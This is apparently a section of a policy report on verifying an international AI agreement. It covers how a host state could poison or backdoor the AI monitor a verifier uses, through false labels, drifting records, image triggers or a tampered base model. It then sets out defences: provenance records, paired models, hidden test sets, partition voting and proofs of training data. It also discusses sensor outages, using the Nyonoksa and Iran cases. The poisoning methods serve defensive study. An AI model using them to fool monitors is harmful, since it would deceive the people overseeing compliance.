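A host that started years ahead would have to guess what kind of model the verifier would use. In 2019, when IARPA announced TrojAI, most image-analysis systems were *convolutional networks*, which build up a picture from small local patterns. Over the following years, a different design, the transformer, became a serious competitor. A trigger meant for one design might not work on another. However, Dräger and colleagues tested one of their triggers on 16 networks without tailoring it to any of them, and none classified more than 33% of the trigger pictures correctly. All 16 were convolutional, so the result does not show whether the trigger would have worked on a transformer.

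The verifier might also change its labels. If it divided "data centre" into "training site" and "customer service site", analysts would have to look at the old pictures again and might correct the host's errors. The verifier could also discard old examples whenever it retrained the monitor, or add many new ones from elsewhere.

The host could not properly test its work either. It could train a copy of the monitor on public images, but it would not have the verifier's private data. Brewer and colleagues' results ranged from 0 to 100%, so it would be risky to assume that success with one pair of categories would carry over to another. The only full test would be to expose a real secret site to the real monitor. Even then, if no inspector came, the host could not tell whether the monitor had missed the site or the verifier was quietly gathering more evidence.

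The plan would also have to stay secret for years. If each person who knew had a 0.5% chance of informing each year (an invented figure), a group of 30 would have a 78% chance of exposure over ten years, and a group of five 22%. Five people might be enough, because the builders who put cooling units on a roof wouldn't need to know why. But the verifier would still have the misleading examples in its archive, and someone who came forward years later could tell it where to look.

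Other conditions favour the host. There are few large data centres, and labels are expensive, so a verifier may keep the same examples for decades and train successive monitors on them. A false label could then affect several generations of monitors. Blind spots should also carry over between models more easily than backdoors, because they don't depend on a precise trigger.

A verifier might also start from a general-purpose base model and fine-tune it on its own images. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes how a backdoor in a model that links images with text can persist after others fine-tune it for new tasks. Some of the states with the most data centres to inspect also host companies that develop leading base models. Such a state might be able to affect several monitors by tampering with only one model, but it would have to do so before the verifier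 chose that model and without the company's other customers noticing.

The danger therefore depends on how the verifier builds its monitor. Gradual drift is feasible if the monitor learns each site's normal behaviour from the host's own records and discards old ones. A blind spot is feasible if the host supplies most of the examples of a rare kind of site and nobody else checks the labels. A backdoor is unlikely to work if the host can only arrange what appears in satellite images, but it is more realistic if the host can alter image files and labels or gain access to the base model. Keeping the host's data apart from independently collected data would make most of these attacks harder, but it would not stop a host from designing its declared buildings to look different from its secret ones.

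## How should a state's own data be kept apart from independent data?

A verifier can use a host's data without trusting it, as long as it knows which data came from the host. The IAEA separates its information into what states tell it, the results of its own safeguards activities, and information from other sources, which provide only a small part of the total. States' accounting reports contain about 700,000 entries a year, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

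The agency checks these entries against records from other sources. It matches one state's reported exports of nuclear material with another's reported imports. It also compares a state's stock of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, whose equipment may contain the metal as shielding. The agency has found some third-party tips accurate and others not credible, and it always begins by asking the state concerned.

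These categories show who provided the information, but not who else could have changed it. Parada and colleagues mention a Swedish state agency that hid a government headquarters on aerial photographs by covering the buildings with trees and fields. An analyst who found those photographs in an open archive might have filed them under "other sources", although the state had altered them.

### Borrowing an operator's instruments

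The IAEA sometimes shares measuring equipment with a plant's operator. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, explain that sharing can save money, reduce staff exposure to radiation and provide data that the agency could not get with its own instruments. But an operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs may find it easier to defeat.

The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each arrangement, and the agency requires a study of how someone could attack the system as the two parties will actually use it. The study assumes an opponent with a state's resources, who knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys and can practise on a copy. The equipment stays under seal, and the operator may open it only with the IAEA present. The agency must approve and install every software update. The data must be authenticated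 before the operator can alter them.

If an operator's instrument does not meet these conditions, the agency can still use its readings as a consistency check. Tolk and Zendel write that frustrated partners often ask why the agency doesn't trust them. They answer that such trust would often let the partner alter the equipment or data, which would cast doubt on the independence of the agency's conclusions.

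### Recording where training data came from

An AI verifier could apply the same separation to its training data. Each picture or power record would carry its *provenance*, meaning where it came from and who has handled it. The label needs its own provenance, because the verifier's own satellite might photograph a building that only the host has identified. The verifier should also record whether an earlier monitor suggested the label, because that monitor's errors could otherwise remain in the labels after the verifier had removed the data that caused them.

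Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note about AI companies, recommends a tamper-proof record of all training data. A company could use it to filter out poisoned data before training or to guide its checks afterwards. A treaty verifier would probably find this easier, because it would have much less training data.

The verifier should also keep old versions of the monitor and its data. Suppose the verifier discovers that an electricity company has sent false records for three years. It could return to the last version from before the false records began and retrain it with newer data from other sources. It could then run the retrained monitor on archived evidence to look for violations that the tainted one missed.

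### Two models, with and without the host's data

Provenance records would also let the verifier train two models, one with host-supplied data and one without, and investigate cases where their outputs differ. No published experiment appears to have tested this proposal on a treaty monitor.

Even models trained on identical data disagree sometimes, because training involves random choices. Suppose two such models disagree about 200 of 10,000 site images, while a model trained with the host's data and one trained without it disagree about 300. The extra 100 might only mean that the host's data made the first model more accurate. But if 80 of them showed converted factories, and the model trained with the host's data called nearly all of these warehouses, the verifier should check the host's labels for such buildings.

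Running both models on new evidence could also expose a backdoor without anyone having to search for its trigger. If the host displayed the trigger at a secret site, the model trained on the host's data would miss the site, but the other model might not. The comparison would fail if both models were built from the same corrupted base model.

### Tests that no host has seen

The verifier also needs a test set that no host has seen. A host that knew the test pictures could supply training data that caused the monitor to make errors only on other pictures. A separate team should therefore choose the test pictures and confirm their labels through inspections or other independent evidence. At its January 2025 workshop, the IAEA heard a similar suggestion, to develop internal benchmarks for satellite images under the conditions its analysts face.

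A small test proves little about rare sites. If a monitor recognises all 20 converted factories in the test set, the verifier can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 14% of such sites. The monitor would have to recognise about 300 without a mistake to lower that limit to 1%. The verifier would also have to replace the test pictures from time to time, because each time it uses the results to choose between monitors, it favours those that happen to do well on those pictures.

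### Voting among separate models

Provenance helps only if the verifier knows which sources the host controls. Partition voting can limit the damage from sources secretly connected to the host. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts with a fixed rule and trains one sub-model on each. The sub-models vote on every new input. Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

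Levine and Feizi's guarantee is measured in individual examples, but a host could supply thousands. *FLCert* (2022) assigns each contributor to one group by user ID, which the contributor cannot change after registration. A dishonest contributor can affect only its own group's model, however much data it sends.

Suppose a treaty monitor has 25 sub-models, and they vote 18 to 7 for "violation". A host that can influence five of them, perhaps through a ministry, an electricity company and three firms, can at most change five votes. The result would then be 13 to 12, so the finding would stand. With six, the host could reverse it to 12 to 13. In general, the number of changed votes that a finding can survive is:

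(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Here that is 11 / 2, or 5. An exact tie would need a separate rule.

The same calculation applies when the monitor clears a site. If the host may have influenced five sub-models, a vote of 17 to 8 for "no violation" is not safe, because it could have been 12 to 13 without that influence. The verifier should require at least 18 votes. It could also exclude any sub-models trained on data that it knows came from the host.

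The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Each source contributes to only one sub-model, and cannot choose which.
- No single team that the host has misled labels the data for many of the sub-models.
- If the sub-models share a base model, it is clean. A backdoor in it could change all 25 votes.
- The new picture or reading is itself sound. If the host stages a convincing scene, it may fool every sub-model.

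*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) mentions another version that divides the data by time period. It protects against an attacker who starts too late or stops too soon. It would be much less useful against a host that had supplied misleading data for years, because that host could have affected data from most of the periods.

### The cost in accuracy

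Each sub-model learns from less data, so it makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They also tested a version in which all the sub-models first learned general visual features from the whole collection without its labels. This version was much more accurate, but its guarantee covers only false labels and assumes the pictures are trustworthy.

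| Sub-models | Accuracy, separate data only | Added or removed pictures tolerated | Accuracy, shared features | False labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 9 | 91% | 25 |
| 250 | 56% | 5 | 90% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 45% | None | 89% | 392 |

"Tolerated" means at least half the test pictures had a correct answer that the attack provably could not change. With separate data, adding sub-models eventually weakened the guarantee, because the sub-models became too inaccurate to agree.

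The shared-feature version might suit a verifier that had plenty of its own satellite images but relied on hosts for some of the labels. Without shared features, rare sites would be a serious problem. The training set in the earlier example had only 20 pictures of data centres in converted factories. If each came from a different source and the verifier assigned sources to sub-models at random, about 11 of the 25 sub-models would receive none of these pictures.

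Later work has reduced some of these drawbacks. Wang and Feizi used 1.28 million images and made each sub-model smaller. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but classifying the test images took roughly six to eight times as long. They found that the number of sub-models a verifier can use without losing accuracy depends on how much data it has relative to the difficulty of the task. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), accuracy on one dataset of linked records fell to just over 20% with 100 sub-models, but additional training methods generally restored it to between 70% and 80%.

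Fewer sub-models may also be enough. The usual guarantee assumes that a single bad example can change a sub-model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each sub-model can withstand. With ten sub-models, its method guaranteed resistance to up to 26.5% more false labels than the usual method did with 1,000. The main results are for idealised, infinitely wide neural networks.

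*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to language models, which makes it relevant to monitors that read documents. In the paper's backdoor tests, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6% but made the system much slower to answer.

### Judging before reading the declaration

A host could also exploit measurement errors if it sees the verifier's measurements before filing its declaration, as Tolk and Zendel point out.

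Suppose a site draws 100 MW, the verifier's meter can be wrong by up to 0.5 MW, and the verifier accepts any declaration within 0.5 MW of the reading. If the host learned that the meter had read 99.5 MW, it could declare 99 MW and hide 1 MW. If it had to declare first, 99 MW would pass only if the meter read the full 0.5 MW too low.

The verifier should also form its first judgement before it opens the declaration. An analyst who knows the host has declared 70 MW may interpret an unclear thermal image to fit that figure. If most hosts in an AI monitor's training data were honest, the declared figure would usually be right, and the monitor might likewise learn to repeat it and give the sensor data little weight.

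An agreement could prevent both problems with hashes. The host would send a hash of its declaration, and the verifier would record a judgement based on independent data and send a hash of that judgement. Both sides would then reveal their documents, and neither could change its own to suit the other's. The verifier could make a second judgement after reading the declaration, but it would keep the first and record which evidence had changed its judgement.

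This order does not suit every check. Compute accounting starts from the host's list of jobs, so the verifier has to read the list before testing it. The verifier also needs some facts about the site, such as which cable supplies which hall, and inspectors should confirm these when they install the instruments.

### Can a host's records clear it?

The two kinds of data will sometimes disagree. One possible rule is that inspectors may use host-supplied data to raise a suspicion but not, by itself, to dismiss one. A cheating host has a strong reason to forge records that make it look innocent. Hosts rarely have a reason to forge evidence against themselves, though one might cause false alarms to waste inspectors' time or to learn what prompts a visit.

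The main objection to this rule is that it makes innocence hard to prove. Suppose an agreement covers 200 honest sites and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of them, or ten, each year. If inspectors can investigate only six a year, the backlog will grow by four a year, and 20 false alarms will be unresolved after five years.

The rule is therefore fair only if the verifier can investigate alarms about as fast as they arise. The host's explanation can still help by showing the verifier where to look. Iran's claim that uranium particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts became much stronger once Pakistan let the IAEA sample similar parts. According to the IAEA document, the agency resolves most concerns raised by outside information after contacting the state, which suggests that such a rule can work when inspectors have good access.

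Where no independent evidence exists, as with old chips scrapped without witnesses, the verifier should record the case as unresolved.

### Arranged scenes and unusual sites

Separating the data by source does not protect against arranged scenes. If every declared data centre has the same rooftop cooling units, both paired models and all 25 sub-models could learn the same false shortcut. The provenance record should therefore show who controlled the scene as well as who controlled the camera. Images from before the agreement would be useful, because the host had less reason to plan its buildings around a future monitor, but they would not show newer designs.

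Excluding host data can also make a monitor less accurate. If the host supplied 15 of the 20 pictures of converted factories, a model trained without them would have only five examples. It might miss secret sites of this kind or raise false alarms at compliant ones.

The verifier could keep the host's examples and check a random sample of their labels. If three of the 15 labels were wrong, visiting five of the sites would give a 74% chance of finding at least one error. Inspectors could also take their own pictures there. Another suggestion from the IAEA workshop was to add synthetic training data and test how well it works in practice. Synthetic pictures of unusual sites would be only as accurate as the verifier's knowledge of what those sites look like.

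### Protecting the host from a biased monitor

A verifier can also corrupt a monitor. A rival government might supply labels that train the monitor to flag the host's ordinary data centres as suspicious, then use the false alarms to demand inspections and learn commercial or military secrets.

The IAEA has some protection against bias in human judgement. A team evaluates each state with standard methods, and several levels of reviewers check the team's report. Staff may not take instructions from outside the agency. An AI verifier could copy these rules, but reviewers might not notice a bias hidden inside a trained model.

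Partition voting can protect the host too. If a rival might have influenced five of the 25 sub-models, a 13 to 12 vote for "violation" should not be grounds for an accusation. The verifier could also give the host a hash of the monitor before each inspection period, so that the verifier could not later substitute a more hostile version.

The simplest protection would be to give the host a copy of the monitor, but the host could use it to practise evading detection. A neutral team could test the monitor instead. Another possibility is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later ask questions about both.

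*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of a finished language model without proving how its developer trained it. The auditor chooses the test text so that the developer cannot adjust the model to it. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for the operations it covered. A host could use such a proof to check, for example, that the monitor did not flag its sites more often than similar sites elsewhere, but the host would still need to trust whoever chose the comparison sites.

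### Shared datasets and proofs of training

Members of an agreement could also build one dataset together and let everyone inspect it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would provide training data to AI developers and check that they had used nothing else. As proof, the developer would hand over copies of the model saved during training and a list of the data used between them. The trust would repeat some of the training steps and reject the proof if its results differed too much from the developer's.

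For a small monitor, members could repeat the whole training run. Wang and Feizi's large image model took only 5.3 hours to train on one graphics processor. To get matching results, the members would need the same code and starting numbers and would have to control small hardware differences. But a host with the full dataset could train its own copy and practise against it. If members shared the training data but kept the test set secret, they could detect some weaknesses that the host had not found, though the host could still practise.

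Repeating the training of a large base model would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to prove what data was used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the fact that a model briefly predicts recent training examples unusually well. A checker can test copies of the model saved during training to see whether the declared data was used at the declared time. The tests can take as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. But they miss small additions of undeclared data and cannot yet detect backdoors, which may take only a few hundred documents to plant.

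Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, can test both whether a developer used particular data and whether it left the data out. Their software keeps a signed record of every training step and repeats a random 1% of the steps. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19%. The chance of catching undeclared data is roughly:

1 − 0.99^(number of altered steps)

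The chance of detection would be about 92% if a developer spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps, but only about 5% if it put them all into five steps, although the attack might then work less well. Liu and Sharma's experiments spread the undeclared data evenly. Their faster version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter the program that signs the record, which runs on the developer's own computers. This assumption is risky if a state is helping the developer.

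Even a perfect proof would show only which data the developer used, not whether the labels were correct or whether anyone had staged the scenes.

A host might also want to check whether a model supposedly trained without its data really was. It could test whether the model seemed unusually familiar with that data, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such tests are not sound proof, because nobody can reliably measure how often they give false alarms. They recommend planting special examples, called canaries, in the data beforehand. The host could generate 1,000 random strings, put one in its records and keep the other 999 private. If the model had not been trained on those records, there would be only a one-in-1,000 chance of a neutral tester finding that it recognised the planted string better than all the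 others.

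## When does a mismatch show cheating rather than a fault?

Even if a verifier knows who supplied every record, it still has to work out why two records disagree. In honest data centres, batteries die, clocks drift, cleaners knock seals loose, and an AI monitor may mistake an unfamiliar cooling system for a violation. All of these can look like tampering. A host can also disguise tampering as a fault, for instance by letting a battery run flat in the week it wants a camera off.

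Rerunning a declared computing job can also produce a mismatch. Chips round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result, and faults or cosmic rays occasionally corrupt a chip's memory. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of such memory errors, one giving a rate of up to one per billion hours of a device's computation and the other up to thirty. At the higher rate, the 50,000-chip site in the earlier examples would have about one error a month. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating any calculation that gives a very different result, since a random error is unlikely to recur, but a verifier can't do the same with a missing hour of video.

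### How often an alarm means cheating

An anomaly is less suspicious if innocent faults often cause the same thing. Suppose an agreement uses 5,000 sensors, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any month. Suppose also that each month there is a 1% chance that a host cheats in a way that causes one anomaly. These figures are assumptions. The verifier would see about five innocent faults a month, and on average 0.01 anomalies from cheating:

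chance that an anomaly is cheating = 0.01 / (0.01 + 5) = 0.2%

A verifier that made an accusation after every anomaly would be wrong about 500 times for each time it was right.

The verifier could instead arrange the sensors in 2,500 pairs, with both sensors in a pair checking the same activity in different ways. If faults are independent, the chance that both fail in the same month is one in a million. That gives 0.0025 double faults a month across all the pairs, or one every 33 years. If cheating is as likely as before and disturbs both sensors:

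chance that a double anomaly is cheating = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 80%

But two sensors in the same building may share a power supply, a network connection or a faulty software update. Even a small share of common faults greatly weakens the evidence:

| Share of each sensor's faults that also hit its partner | Innocent double faults a month | Chance that a double anomaly is cheating |
|---|---|---|
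| None | 0.0025 | 80% |
| 1% | 0.027 | 27% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 4% |

Separate power supplies and networks may therefore help more than extra sensors on the same cable. Counting only failures within the same hour would exclude most coincidental failures, but not those with a shared cause, which tends to stop both sensors at once.

The 1% chance of cheating is the hardest figure to justify. If it were 0.1%, cheating would be the cause of only 29% of double anomalies with no shared causes. A government that already believes a host is cheating will choose a higher figure and find the same anomaly more convincing, as the US and British governments did with the gaps in Iraq's accounts in 2002 and 2003.

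The verifier can also count faults over time. If ten hosts each have 500 sensors, every host should have about six faults a year. A given host would have 15 or more by chance only about once in 700 years. Heat, dust or a bad batch of sensors could cause such an excess without any cheating, so the verifier could swap some of the sensors with another host's. If the faults moved with the sensors, the sensors probably caused them.

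A cheat can imitate an ordinary fault but usually needs it to happen at a particular time, so the timing of an outage can be better evidence of cheating than the damage is.

### The stations that fell silent after Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed seven people. The worldwide network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) includes about 80 stations that detect radioactive particles in the air, and seven of them were in Russia. Two days after the explosion, the stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting. By 13 August only two of the seven were still sending data (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

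The outages roughly followed the radioactive cloud. A CTBTO simulation, described in the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, shows the cloud reaching Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo, in Siberia, on 13 August, the day the Zalesovo station stopped transmitting. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reports that two stations away from the cloud's path kept working. It also notes that Russia's Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the weapons test.

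Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov then said that sharing the data was "entirely voluntary" and that the accident was none of the organisation's business. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reports that a CTBTO spokesperson agreed that sharing was not binding, partly because the treaty has not taken full effect. Ryabkov was defending a right to withhold data, which would have been irrelevant if the network had simply failed.

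Pollack (2019) reports in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* that the researcher Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. But Russia claimed a network problem, which could have been a shared cause. The match with the cloud's path is better evidence of a deliberate shutdown, though it is incomplete because one of the silent stations, Bilibino, lay outside the simulation's map. The Fiji Times reported at the time that the cause was unclear.

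A real network failure should delay readings without destroying them, so a host that blames its network should be able to supply the missing data later. By 20 August two stations, Peleduy and Bilibino, were transmitting again and sending their missing readings, and the CTBTO's head praised the Russian operators' cooperation. Dubna and Kirov were still disconnected.

Without prompt data from the nearest stations, outsiders could not work out the full mix of isotopes in the cloud, and that mix might have revealed the design of the weapon's engine. Russia's weather service later reported four isotopes that pointed to nuclear fission, but Pollack writes that they showed little else. Data from further away could not fully replace the missing readings, because short-lived isotopes decayed on the way. One of the four, strontium-91, has a half-life of about 9.7 hours, so about one atom in 40 would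 have remained when the cloud reached Dubna, but only one in 30 million when it reached Mongolia ten days after the explosion.

### Iran's missing recordings

Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran accepted cameras and meters beyond those that ordinary safeguards require, including cameras to monitor workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying it completely in February 2021. The equipment kept recording, but Iran held the recordings under IAEA seal. The IAEA hoped that, if Iran returned to the deal, it could use them to recover its *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of what Iran had made and where it was.

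In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment, and data was lost. According to infonews.ca, it destroyed one camera and badly damaged another. Iran accused Israel of sabotage. The head of Iran's nuclear programme said there was no need for the cameras because the other parties had broken their commitments. Iran allowed replacements in December. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) states that the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

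In June 2022, Iran had 27 IAEA cameras removed, the last of those operating under the nuclear deal. The New Arab's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras* describes this as apparent retaliation for an IAEA board resolution that criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium particles at undeclared sites. About 40 cameras stayed in place under ordinary safeguards. The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks, but Iran did not allow this.

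By September 2025, the IAEA could no longer restore its knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, their main moving parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Before the attacks of June 2025, inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed at declared plants, but they could not tell from that count how many others Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

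After the attacks the agency also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and in November 2026 it still had no access to the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contained nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

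Iran says monitoring cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption would confuse cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

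Fear of attack is a stronger explanation than the one Iran gave for doing without cameras in 2021, because Iran has been bombed twice since then. But inspectors would still not know where the uranium is, even if the reason for a gap were entirely honest.

### What to do about a gap

An AI agreement could set rules for gaps before any occurred:

| Rule | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair deadline | Limits how long the host can use a fault as cover | The host may be able to finish its secret work before the deadline |
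| Spare sensor | Keeps recording while the other is broken | The same fault, or the same order from the host, may stop both |
| Right to visit after a gap | Lets inspectors recount chips and examine the broken part | Inspectors may find no trace of what the chips computed |
| Obstruction counts as a breach | Removes the need to prove why the host refused access | The host may have a genuine safety reason |
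| Graded findings | Separate what inspectors know from what they suspect | Governments may ignore a weak finding or treat it as proof of guilt |

The repair deadline should depend on how much the host could do during the outage. In three days, the 50,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly what it took to train the most powerful AI systems of 2024. If every sensor at such a site failed, three days would be too long. The host could have longer to fix a single broken camera if a power meter and a network tap were still working.

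A visit would help less here than in nuclear inspections. Uranium leaves particles behind, but chips look the same after training a forbidden model as after serving customers, and staff could have copied the model elsewhere. The verifier would therefore need spare sensors that kept recording, or logs that the host had committed to before the outage.

If a first check leaves the cause unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly strong responses. The verifier could ask for clarification, then inspect the suspicious site more intensively, for example by checking a larger random sample of chips or interviewing more staff. If necessary, it could ask to examine the host's code directly, which would sacrifice some confidentiality. In an extreme case, it could demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.

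Switching off 50,000 chips for ten days would lose 12 million chip-hours. These would be worth about $24 million at $2 an hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100 chip in another calculation. An agreement could compensate a host that turned out to be innocent.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to treat a refusal to cooperate. An agreement could presume that the host is hiding a violation, or make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second is safer because the verifier does not have to guess the host's motive. The rule should cover only refusals of repairs or access. If it also covered the original damage, a rival could put an innocent host in breach by sabotaging a sensor. Under such a rule, the damage at Karaj would not have counted against Iran, but any refusal to let inspectors replace the cameras would have. After Nyonoksa, Russia could argue that it had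 no duty to send the data, so an AI agreement should make transmission compulsory from the start.

In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance and found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. It did not find that Iran had diverted any. An AI verifier could similarly grade its findings as an explained fault, an unresolved gap, an obstruction or a proven violation.

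### Automatic penalties or political judgement

Automatic consequences would make it harder for allies to protect a host. When the IAEA's board criticised Iran in June 2022, 30 of its 35 members voted in favour, but Russia and China voted against. A majority was enough to pass the resolution, but if the board had needed unanimity, those two votes would have blocked it.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out that speed also matters, because finding a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and its consequences, and to have a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity. The consequences could start with extra inspections and extend to suspending market access. Baker and colleagues suggest partial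 penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a host cannot build up a serious violation from many small, doubtful ones.

But Daley also argues that evidence alone cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

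Baker and colleagues cite an earlier arms control study that favoured a permanent commission of experts from the treaty parties to settle ambiguities promptly. The commission could consider explanations that a fixed rule would not cover, but rivals might still disagree about what the evidence meant.

The sensor example suggests that a double anomaly should not trigger sanctions automatically. With automatic penalties, the verifier would wrongly punish a host about once in 33 years if all faults were independent, but about once every four months if 10% of faults hit both sensors. Automatic visits at that higher rate would be a nuisance, but automatic trade sanctions would probably destroy the agreement.

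Repairs and visits should therefore be automatic, while serious penalties should require a vote with a fixed deadline. Refusing a visit could bring an automatic penalty, because a refusal is the host's decision and cannot result from a random fault. Even then, the host should be able to propose a safe alternative that gives inspectors the same evidence, such as moving the equipment to a neutral site if the building is under threat of attack.
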